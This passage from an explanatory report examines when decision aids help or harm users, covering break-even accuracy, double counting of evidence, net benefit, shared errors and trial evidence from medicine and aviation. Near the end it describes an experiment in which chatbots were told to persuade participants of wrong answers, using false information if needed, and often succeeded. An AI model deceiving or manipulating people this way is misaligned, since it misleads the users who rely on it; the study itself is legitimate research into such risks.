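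The 70% figure was a useful summary of the experiments available at the time, but it averages over tasks with very different values of g and l. The break-even accuracies in the table above range from 26% to 80%, so a buyer who applied a 70% rule throughout would reject some helpful aids and accept a harmful one. Wickens and Dixon also found that the aid's accuracy affected performance more when people had a heavy workload, presumably because they had less attention left for checking.

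Access to the raw data matters for the same reason. When the aid stayed silent, its users lost only 2.5 percentage points in Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, which had a 90-second limit, but 37.7 in the flight simulator, which had a ten-second limit. Someone who cannot see the raw data and can only guess at a yes-or-no question will benefit from any aid that is right more than half the time.

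Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, put the accuracy threshold at around 0.75 and noted that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it. Their experiments show why accuracy alone can't determine whether an aid helps. Student pilots kept a cursor inside a target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come too close, and an imperfect alert warned them of conflicts. The basic version of the alert was right on 60 of 80 aircraft in both experiments, but it made different mistakes in each.

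| | Conflicts missed | False alarms | Aid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 10 | 10 | 75% |
| Experiment 2 | 4 | 16 | 75% |

Pilots were less inclined to act on the alert that gave more false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately with it and did better on the steering task. Wickens and Colcombe's explanation is that false alarms and misses damage different kinds of trust. Frequent false alarms make people slower to respond when an alarm sounds (the cry-wolf effect). Frequent misses, which did more harm in this task, make people distrust silence, so they have to keep checking the display themselves and neglect other work.

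False alarms can do more harm than this. In the prescribing experiment, students acted on nearly two thirds of them. The pilots could see on the traffic display that no aircraft was too close, whereas the students had to open and read a drug reference. Problems are also much rarer in practice than in the cockpit experiments, where about half of the aircraft were on a conflicting path. When problems are rare, an alert that catches nearly all of them will usually produce many false alarms, and in some air traffic control systems more than half of alarms may be false.

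### How an informative aid can do harm

The break-even rule treats the aid's advice as either right or wrong. But an aid can give accurate information and still make decisions worse if its users already have that information and count it twice.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, set out a mathematical model of this problem. Its central result divides the benefit of an aid into two parts:

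Benefit = value of the aid's new information − penalty for misusing it

The value of the new information is how much better a perfectly rational user's decisions would be if she saw the aid's output in addition to what she already knew. It can be zero but never negative, because a rational user can ignore output that contains nothing new. The penalty measures how far the actual user's decisions depart from the rational user's. If the penalty is larger than the value, the aid does harm.

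Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain complaint have a disease. A doctor orders a test that is positive in 60% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. A positive result is therefore six times as likely in a patient who has the disease, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds of disease start at 1 to 9, and a positive result multiplies them by 6:

1 : 9 → 6 : 9, or a 40% chance of disease

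The doctor then consults an aid, which reads the same test result and reports that it points to the disease. She has learned nothing new, and the chance is still 40%. But if she treats the aid as a second, independent source, she multiplies the odds by 6 again:

6 : 9 → 36 : 9, or an 80% chance of disease

Suppose she sees 1,000 patients and treats anyone she thinks has a more than 50% chance of disease. Of the 100 who have the disease, 60 test positive, as do 90 of the 900 who don't.

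| | Sick patients left untreated | Healthy patients treated | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the test once | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Counts it again through the aid | 40 | 90 | 130 |

The aid removes 40 errors and adds 90. It repeats the test result faithfully and is right on 870 of the 1,000 patients, but the doctor makes 30 more errors with it. (If leaving a sick patient untreated is much worse than treating a healthy one, she may still be doing more good than before, but then she should have set her threshold lower than 50% in the first place.)

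The same case shows how the model's equation works. One way to score a probability estimate is by its average squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. For patients with a positive test, an estimate of 40% scores 0.24 and an estimate of 80% scores 0.40. The increase of 0.16 is the misuse penalty, and it equals the square of the gap between 80% and 40%. Since the new information is worth nothing, the aid's benefit is −0.16.

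Treating the aid as an independent source is sometimes right. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If they use unrelated evidence, one flag means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but two mean an 83.1% chance. A doctor who combined the flags would be right to act, although neither flag alone would justify treatment. To combine them correctly, she has to know whether the aid used evidence that she didn't.

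### Low, middle and high overlap

To work out when double counting does more harm than good, Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of equally useful clues. The user has some of these clues, and the aid uses some. Overlap is the share of the aid's clues that the user already has. The user knows how good her own evidence and the aid's are, and her only mistake is to treat them as independent.

The table applies their formula to a case where the user's clues are as informative as her general background knowledge. Working alone, she has an average squared error of 0.50 (lower is better).

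| | Aid has 30% as much evidence as the user | Aid has as much evidence as the user |
|---|---|---|
| User with aid, 25% overlap | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| User with aid, 67% overlap | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| User with aid, 85% overlap | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Aid alone | 0.77 | 0.50 |

When overlap is below 50%, most of the aid's clues are new to the user, and even a weak aid helps. The aided user does better than either the user or the aid alone, until the aid becomes so strong that her double counting makes her do worse than the aid alone.

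When overlap is in the middle range (50% to 75% in this example), a weak aid does harm and a stronger one helps. At 67% overlap, the user is better off with the aid only if it has at least two thirds as much evidence as she does. This threshold is another kind of break-even point, and it rises with overlap.

When overlap is higher still, the aided user is never the best option. The user should work alone if the aid is less accurate than she is, and the aid should work alone if it is more accurate. The 75% boundary moves up when the user's own clues count for more compared with her background knowledge.

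The model also explains why a better benchmark score may not help users. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mostly on the kind of work, so a new version of an aid that uses more data from the same sources will tend to repeat what its users know in about the same proportion as before. Overlap falls if the aid gains a new source, such as another sensor or records that the user never sees.

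The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment seem to have double counted in this way, but they also gave the AI too little weight overall, which the model doesn't account for. Nobody has measured overlap in real work well enough to test the boundaries, and Amin and colleagues leave this to future research. The model is more useful for deciding what to ask about an aid, such as what evidence it has that its users lack, than for calculating whether to buy it.

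### When the aid does more of the work

Aids differ in how much of a decision they take over. Hospital software might only highlight abnormal test results, or it might also suggest a diagnosis or even recommend a treatment. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared systems that did more of the work with systems that did less. The original studies rarely reported the size of their effects, so the analysis used rank correlations, which show whether two things rise and fall together but not by how much.

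| | Correlation with the amount of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
| Subjective workload | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine performance and worse performance after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall farther. In the break-even rule, it suggests that g and l tend to rise together as a system takes on more of the work. The break-even accuracy could then go up or down, depending on which rises faster, and rank correlations can't show that. The breakdowns in these experiments also differed from wrong advice, because the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand, which at least tells them that something is wrong.

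The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with ones that also chose an action. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The analysis concluded that people are most vulnerable when a system starts choosing actions for them. This is plausible, because someone who still has to choose what to do has a reason to keep track of the situation. But judging by the results for each study, the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both by the same research group, so it is weak evidence for a sharp boundary.

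### Good aids that people use too little

Break-even accuracy also depends on how much good advice people accept. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present, with and without an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and a level of certainty. The aid's d′, a measure of how well it could tell signals from everything else, was 3. That corresponds to about 93% accuracy when signals are present in half of the cases and misses are as common as false alarms.

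The researchers compared the participants' results with several mathematical models of how a person might combine the aid's judgement with their own, ranging from perfectly efficient to very inefficient. Participants did little better than the least efficient models predicted. They also used the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's judgement. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about clinical work.

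Under-reliance makes g smaller, so an aid has to be more accurate to break even. This happened even in the flight simulator experiment, the best-known demonstration of people following an aid too much. When the aid's advice was correct, participants still got 5.65% of events wrong. If they had got all of those events right and done no worse when the aid failed, g would have been 18.35 points instead of 12.7, and the break-even accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 74%.

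## Weighing errors by their cost and by who makes them

An aid that clears its break-even accuracy can still do more harm than good, because the break-even rule treats every error as equally bad. In Skitka's simulator, the aid removed about 11.2 errors per 100 events and added about 6.2. If an added error cost twice as much as a removed one, its users came out slightly behind, with 12.4 units of new harm against 11.2 units avoided. The balance tips when an added error costs about 1.8 times as much as a removed one:

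11.18 ÷ 6.19 = 1.8

Skitka did not weight the errors by how much harm they would do, and a missed gauge in a simulator hurts nobody. In a real cockpit, one error could easily do more than 1.8 times as much harm as another, since shutting down a working engine is far worse than missing a routine radio call. Given the confidence interval for the aided group's lead, the 1.8 ratio could also be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.5.

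When errors differ in kind, each kind needs its own cost:

Change in harm = sum of (added errors × cost) − sum of (removed errors × cost)

A negative result means the aid reduces total harm. Only relative harm matters, so an assessor can set the harm of one kind of error at 1 and express the others as multiples of it. The simulator's 6.19 added errors consisted of 2.26 missed events and 3.93 wrong directives followed. If following a wrong directive did no harm, a missed event could be almost five times as harmful as a removed error before the aid did net harm.

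An aid that raises the number of errors can also be worth using if the errors it prevents are bad enough compared with the ones it causes. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 drug orders, doctors using the prescribing software let through about 7 fewer dangerous drugs but left out about 56 more safe ones. The software would still do more good than harm if letting a dangerous drug through was more than about eight times as bad as leaving out a safe one.

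The break-even accuracy changes too. If an added error costs r times as much as a removed one, the rule becomes:

Break-even accuracy = (r × l) ÷ (g + r × l)

With r at 2, the simulator's break-even accuracy rises from 80% to 89%, just above the 88% that the aid achieved.

The result would also change if the group averages hid some of the errors the aid added. If the simulator's aid caused two more errors per 100 events than the averages show, and prevented two more, the net change would be the same but the ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.6.

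### Net benefit

Many doctors could say how likely a disease must be before they would act on it, though few could say how many times worse one error is than another. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, uses that threshold probability to weigh the two errors. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten prostate biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which makes her threshold probability 10%. In ten patients at exactly that risk, finding the one cancer just makes up for nine unnecessary biopsies, so she treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

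Net benefit counts the cancers found and subtracts the false alarms at this exchange rate. If t is the threshold probability, then:

Net benefit = true positives − false positives × t ÷ (1 − t)

The result is usually divided by the number of patients. Vickers and Elkin designed the method for prediction models and diagnostic tests, but the same arithmetic works for people making decisions with and without an aid. In an invented screening programme, 50 of 1,000 people have cancer.

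| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 40 | 35 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 15 |
| Healthy people called back | 90 | 63 |
| Total errors | 100 | 78 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 40 − 90 ÷ 9 = 30 | 35 − 63 ÷ 9 = 28 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 40 − 90 ÷ 4 = 17.5 | 35 − 63 ÷ 4 = 19.25 |

The aid cuts total errors by 22, but at a 10% threshold it leaves the programme worse off, by the equivalent of finding two fewer cancers per 1,000 people. At a 20% threshold, where a missed cancer counts as only four times as bad as a false alarm, the programme is better off with the aid. The break-even threshold is about 16%.

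Counting all errors equally amounts to using a 50% threshold, where a doctor would order a biopsy only if cancer was more likely than not. Hardly anyone would choose that threshold for a dangerous disease. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists a measure such as net benefit among the essential results to report.

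Reasonable people choose different thresholds. Van Calster's team describe a model that helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery for ovarian tumours. Many recommend a threshold of 10%, they note, but clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needs, and at 40% she accepts up to 1.5. An assessor should calculate net benefit across the whole plausible range, which a decision curve plots. If people do better with the aid at every threshold in the range, nobody has to agree on a single threshold. If the curves with and without the aid cross within the range, as in the invented programme, the choice depends on whose preferences count.

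An aid also takes time and money to use. Vickers and colleagues account for this by asking how many people a clinic would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 500, the burden of testing 1,000 people cancels the benefit of finding two cancers. Subtracting two from the aided figure at the 20% threshold leaves 17.25, slightly below the unaided 17.5.

Vickers and colleagues also argue that the option with the highest expected benefit is generally the rational one, even if its advantage isn't statistically significant. Someone choosing between two bus routes that take 30 and 35 minutes on average should take the faster one. But a hospital can often run a larger trial before it commits, and they accept that confidence intervals can help decide whether more research is needed.

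### Whether only the total matters

The argument for judging an aid by total expected harm alone is that if the cost-weighted sum is negative, patients as a group come to less harm with the aid. Refusing it to prevent the errors it adds means accepting the larger harm from the errors it would have removed. That harm also falls on real people, although nobody can identify them afterwards.

#### Patients who would have been treated correctly

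One objection is that the errors an aid adds harm different people from those who would have been harmed without it. The patient who received diltiazem instead of Dilantin would probably have been fine if the nurse had relied on the medication record. It may be little comfort to him that the dispensing cabinet prevents other errors. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe planning the use of such tools as balancing gain for certain patients against damage for others.

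The philosopher Patrick Lin raised the same worry about self-driving cars. If they halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads, he wrote, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and being involved in 4,000 new deaths. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, reply that we should judge the decision to introduce the cars by the risks people face when it is made, before anyone knows who the victims will be. A windscreen glued into its frame may occasionally delay a rescue, but having one was still in the victim's interest because it made him safer overall. Similarly, a patient whose case is equally likely to be any of Skitka's 100 events would face an 11% risk of error with the aid and a 16% risk without it.

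Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think a liberal state may not sacrifice one person's basic rights for the benefit of others, however large the benefit. They argue that nobody is sacrificed if everyone's risk falls, so this reply does not depend on adding up harm across people. They accept that the reply fails if the risk rises for an identifiable group.

On the 12 events where Skitka's aid failed, the risk of error rose from about 1% to 53%. If those events had been patients with a recognisable kind of tumour, the patients would have had good reason to refuse the aid. Someone who cared only about total harm would still have to accept it if there were no better arrangement. Usually it is possible to do better by switching the aid off for that group, but only if somebody has identified the group.

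Others may think that an error added by an aid is worse in itself than one it removes, whoever suffers it. To reject the simulator's aid on this ground alone, they would have to count one added error as worse than 1.8 removed errors of the same severity.

#### The same error everywhere

Unaided doctors make different mistakes from one another, but a faulty aid can give the same wrong answer to every doctor who uses it. Repetition does not by itself change the expected number of errors, so an aid that adds six errors per 100 cases adds six whether they are scattered or all of one kind. It becomes a problem when organisations rely on one person to catch another's mistakes, because the aid may have given both people the same wrong answer.

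Suppose each of two readers independently misses 10% of cancers, and the clinic calls back anyone whom either reader flags. Together they miss 1%. With an aid, each reader misses only 6%, but both miss the same cancers, so the clinic also misses 6% and does worse even though each reader has improved. Real readers' misses overlap even without an aid, because some cancers are hard for everyone, so the real change would be smaller. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this problem in 2021, showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent judges would.

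Buying aids from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models were more likely to share their errors, so the overlap may not shrink as models improve.

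Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend shared algorithms against several objections, mainly in hiring. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. That defence doesn't carry over to medicine, where the number of wrong diagnoses isn't fixed. But they also argue that faults may be easier to detect and eliminate when outcomes depend on a single algorithm, and this does apply to medicine. A software update can correct an error in every hospital at once, which is much faster than retraining thousands of doctors. Someone still has to notice the error, though, and doctors who all follow the aid will not alert one another to it by disagreeing.

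The practical answer to this objection is to count the errors that get through the whole process, including checks by second readers and pharmacists, instead of only those each user makes. The total then reflects the loss of independent checks.

#### Who answers for the error

If an unaided doctor misreads a scan, the patient knows who made the mistake. If the doctor follows an aid's wrong suggestion, the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer can each blame the others. Hospitals therefore have good reason to settle responsibility before introducing an aid, though unclear responsibility is a weak reason to reject one that reduces harm. If it means that nobody corrects the aid's faults, the comparison of harm with and without the aid should include the extra errors.

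Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that it is fair to blame a user for an error only if the user had a real chance to prevent it. In the period they cite, German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres. If self-driving cars had even fewer, an idle passenger could hardly stay alert enough to prevent one, and publicly blaming the passenger for a death would be a form of defamation. They suggest that owners of such cars could share the costs of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance.

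The user of a decision aid has a better chance than that passenger, because she makes the final decision. But having the right evidence in front of her may not make it fair to blame her. Skitka's participants could see accurate gauges and still followed two thirds of the wrong directives. An organisation that introduces an aid knowing that typical users respond this way should share the responsibility when one of them does.

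### When an aid helps some users and hinders others

A reduction in total harm can also hide the fact that some users do worse with the aid. In a 2004 British study by Paul Taylor and colleagues, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without ImageChecker, a system that put marks, called prompts, on suspicious areas. The team found no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught, and no evidence that the prompts affected more able and less able readers differently.

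Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the readings of the 60 mammograms that showed cancer. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They rated each reader's unprompted performance as the share of cancers caught minus the share of healthy women called back. They then modelled how the effect of the prompts varied with both ratings.

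| | Change in share of cancers caught with prompts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers, 45 easier cancers | +1.6 points | +0.3 to +2.8 |
| 6 strongest readers, 15 harder cancers | −14.5 points | −25.7 to −3.4 |

Prompts therefore seemed to help weaker readers a little and hinder the strongest ones a lot. ImageChecker correctly marked most of the easier cancers but only about a quarter of the harder ones, and a strong reader who would otherwise have searched carefully may have taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance. In absolute numbers, though, the weaker readers gained about 32 detections in nearly 2,000 readings, while the strongest lost about 13 in 89 readings.

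Those 13 lost detections are weak evidence. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the cutoff between the two groups of readers after seeing where the effect seemed to change direction. The confidence intervals don't account for that choice.

Luck may also explain part of the drop, through regression to the mean. Suppose two equally good readers each catch 70% of cancers on average, but in one session the first happens to catch 80% and the second 60%. If they read again with an aid that does nothing, both will tend to score closer to 70%, so the aid will seem to have hurt the "strong" reader and helped the "weak" one.

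Without prompts, the six strongest readers caught 40% of the harder cancers and the other 44 caught 29%. If luck alone explained their lead, the six readers' score would have fallen by about 11 points on a second reading, most of the 14.5-point drop. Povyakalo and colleagues thought regression to the mean was unlikely to matter much, because a reader's rating was not significantly correlated with the share of all cancers she caught. That correlation came close to significance (p = 0.08), so the result doesn't settle the question.

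Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested the idea with a newer AI system and 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Less skilled radiologists appeared to benefit significantly more from AI when they measured unaided skill and benefit on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools didn't reliably predict who would benefit either. The size of the AI's error on a case was a better predictor.

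Reviews of other kinds of imaging tend to find larger benefits for novices. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) reports that less experienced readers generally gained the most. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) found the same in several studies, but many of its experience groups had only one reader. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review covering lung nodules on CT scans, found gains of 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It warns against treating this difference as real, because only one study reported results for senior readers.

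Novices can gain more from good advice and lose more to bad advice. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists did worst when the suggested rating was wrong, although that experiment had no unaided scores. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) did measure how 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers performed before receiving the advice.

| | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
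|---|---|---|
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points |

When the advice was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, apparently twice the loss among radiographers. But the final figures come from only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. Rainey and colleagues averaged the accuracy for each set of images. If we pool all the decisions instead, students lose 6.4 points and radiographers lose 4.1, and most of the gap between the groups disappears.

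There is better evidence that students were easier to sway. They said the AI's diagnosis changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for radiographers, a statistically significant difference. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, so being easy to sway was riskier with this system than it would be with a more accurate one.

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

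| AI advice, easier pictures | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These are shares of all the trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. After adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores, cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets were clearly harder to mislead, though the comparison can't show that military training was the reason. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots were familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right. The public got 52%, hardly better than guessing, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice.

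Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets in both groups rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. But the 44% and 45% rates for rejecting right advice are probably too high. Each cadet saw five easier pictures and had a four in nine chance of receiving AI advice on each, which makes about 524 trials. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover trials where the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it after seeing that the AI agreed would then count as rejecting its advice.

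Under-reliance can still be the more harmful error. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the computer's correct identification of it as civilian. The experiment also counted mistaking a friendly or civilian aircraft for an enemy as the same error as mistaking an enemy for a friend. An assessor of a military aid would want to count them separately.

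### Reporting results by user and case without finding false groups

If evaluators divide users in enough ways, some group will seem to do badly by chance. The best protection is to choose a few groups, and the cutoffs between them, before looking at the results. The organisation should be able to treat these groups differently. A hospital can give trainees a different version of the aid, but it can't do much with the finding that the aid hindered six readers who scored above a cutoff chosen after seeing the results.

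An assessor who groups users by skill should measure skill on one set of cases and the aid's effect on another. The assessor should also keep ratings of case difficulty separate from the trial's readings, ideally by having people outside the trial rate the cases, so that a lucky or unlucky reading can't affect both the rating and the result.

The assessor then has to test the difference between the groups directly. A significant effect in one group but not in the other isn't enough, because that can happen when the effects are the same and one group is smaller. Testing many differences also requires a correction. If an aid affected two groups equally on 15 independent measures, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one difference would reach the usual 5% significance level. Yu and colleagues tested 15 chest X-ray findings and saw an apparent link between experience with AI tools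 and the aid's benefit for one of them, oedema (p = 0.009). The link was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

A report should usually break results down by type of case before type of user. At a minimum, it should separate cases where the aid was right from those where it was wrong, and cases with the problem from those without it. An average over all images would have hidden the radiography students' decline on images that showed disease or injury. Separate figures for missed problems and false alarms also let readers decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

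Each figure should come with the number of users and decisions behind it, since each division of the data leaves less to base a figure on. An assessor who needs about 350 suitable cases to estimate one group's relative self-reliance (RSR) needs about 700 in each group to estimate the difference between two groups with the same precision. Results for individual users are even less certain. Yu and colleagues allowed for this by moving each radiologist's estimated benefit part of the way towards the group average, and a manager should do something similar before deciding that the aid is bad for a particular employee.

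An unexpected finding about a group is still worth reporting if the assessor labels it as exploratory, because the aid may raise that group's risk. The next step is to collect new cases and make that group the planned comparison.

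## Checking whether a trial result holds in daily use

Most of the experiments so far lasted a few hours, and the researchers chose the cases and often planted the aid's errors. Four things usually change when people use the same aid at work.

| Change in daily use | How it can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| The aid is wrong less often | It has fewer chances to add errors | Users may catch a smaller share of its errors |
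| Real problems are rarer | Silence from the aid is usually right | There are fewer errors to remove, and more false alarms for each true one |
| Users have other work | Right advice is worth more to busy people | Busy people have less time to check it |
| Users see long runs of right advice | They reject less good advice | They reject less bad advice |

An aid that errs less often in daily use than it did in the trial usually has a better net effect on its users' errors. But users may also become less vigilant when the aid's errors are rarer, and reweighting the trial results to the aid's real error rate won't account for that.

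When problems are rarer, the net change is usually worse, at least for aids that raise alarms, because false alarms can then cause more errors than the aid prevents. The hypothetical set of 1,000 drug orders is an example.

Competing tasks can raise or lower an aid's net benefit, because busy people also make more errors without an aid. In the pathology experiment, a time limit made the errors that followed bad advice larger but not more frequent. Long runs of correct advice should reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. If the aid is well above its break-even accuracy, this lowers total error but makes each of the aid's failures more dangerous.

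### When an aid fails after a period of good service

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, the students had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the air within safe limits in the meantime. One group did everything by hand. The other three groups each had a different version of an aid that diagnosed the fault. The first version did only that, the second also listed the right actions, and the third also carried them out once the student agreed.

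The researchers told the aided students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly. Its next diagnosis was wrong, and 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The aid still reduced total errors. Aided students got nearly all of the 18 earlier faults right, compared with about 91% for the manual group, so the aid removed about 1.6 errors per student. It added about 0.36 errors per student on the fault it got wrong. These figures give a break-even accuracy of about 80%, the same as in Skitka's simulator, and this aid was right 95% of the time. The estimate is based on a single failure of the aid and assumes that everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis found the right one.

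Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. But they spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had skipped necessary checks, four had opened the right readings but could not recall them correctly, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid. Some commission errors therefore apparently come from looking at the readings without taking them in, whereas Skitka had inferred that they come from failing to look. A computer log of which screens users opened would not reveal this.

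The second experiment also varied the students' history with the aid. The table shows how many followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen it fail once, at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Students were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after the aid had worked correctly for longer. This is evidence against the idea that users keep getting more careless, although two hours is very short compared with years at work. Seeing the aid fail once early on had a clearer effect, cutting the share who followed the wrong diagnosis from 9 of 44 to 2 of 44. Students who had seen the failure slowly regained their trust in the aid but still checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. Surveying users' trust is therefore a poor substitute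 for measuring what they do.

At the end of the first experiment, the researchers took the aid away and everyone worked by hand for 40 minutes. All three aided groups diagnosed faults faster than before they used the aid, and about as accurately. The students whose aid had carried out the actions for them did slightly worse than before at keeping the oxygen within limits, while the other aided students had improved considerably. The only skill that seemed to suffer was one that the aid had taken over completely. The effect was barely statistically significant, but it appeared after just two hours with the aid, and the researchers think it could be larger in real workplaces.

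### Whether people stop following a chatbot that keeps being wrong

Manzey's students could tell when they had ordered the wrong repair because a warning light stayed red, but people who ask a chatbot for advice often get no such signal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much this lack of feedback matters.

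Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it was always right, always wrong or right half the time. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

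The table shows how many participants switched to the chatbot's answer on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, this was a question they had felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence.

| | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
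| Confident and right, with feedback | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Confident and right, no feedback | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied less on a chatbot that had misled them four times. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.)

The third experiment is the most useful to an assessor because, on the fifth question, the participant was always right and the chatbot always wrong, so the rate of switching to the chatbot's answer equals 1 − RSR. When the chatbot had also been wrong on every earlier question, participants gave up 21% of their right answers if they had received feedback and 48% if they had not.

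In the second experiment, people without feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as incorrect more often than the always-right one, but they followed both equally on the last question.

In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from another participant instead of a language model. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, and everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the language model 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. On the last question, 90% switched to the model's answer if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. Past accuracy made less difference for human advisers, where the figures were 51% and 45%, and that difference was not statistically significant.

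The label "AI" probably doesn't explain the model's advantage. Participants with a human adviser guessed about half the time that the adviser was an AI, and those who guessed this were about as likely to switch as those who didn't. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', so the amount of argument may have mattered more. People also seemed better at resisting false claims from a human than from the model. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the model.

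These chatbots were told to persuade people, with false information if necessary, and no working decision aid is wrong every time, so the switching rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The effect of feedback is more likely to carry over, which is a problem for professions where feedback comes late. A radiologist, for example, may not learn about a missed cancer for two years, if ever.

### Field trials in Sweden, Kenya and China

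The MASAI trial in Sweden followed women long enough to count such cancers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading of their mammograms or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

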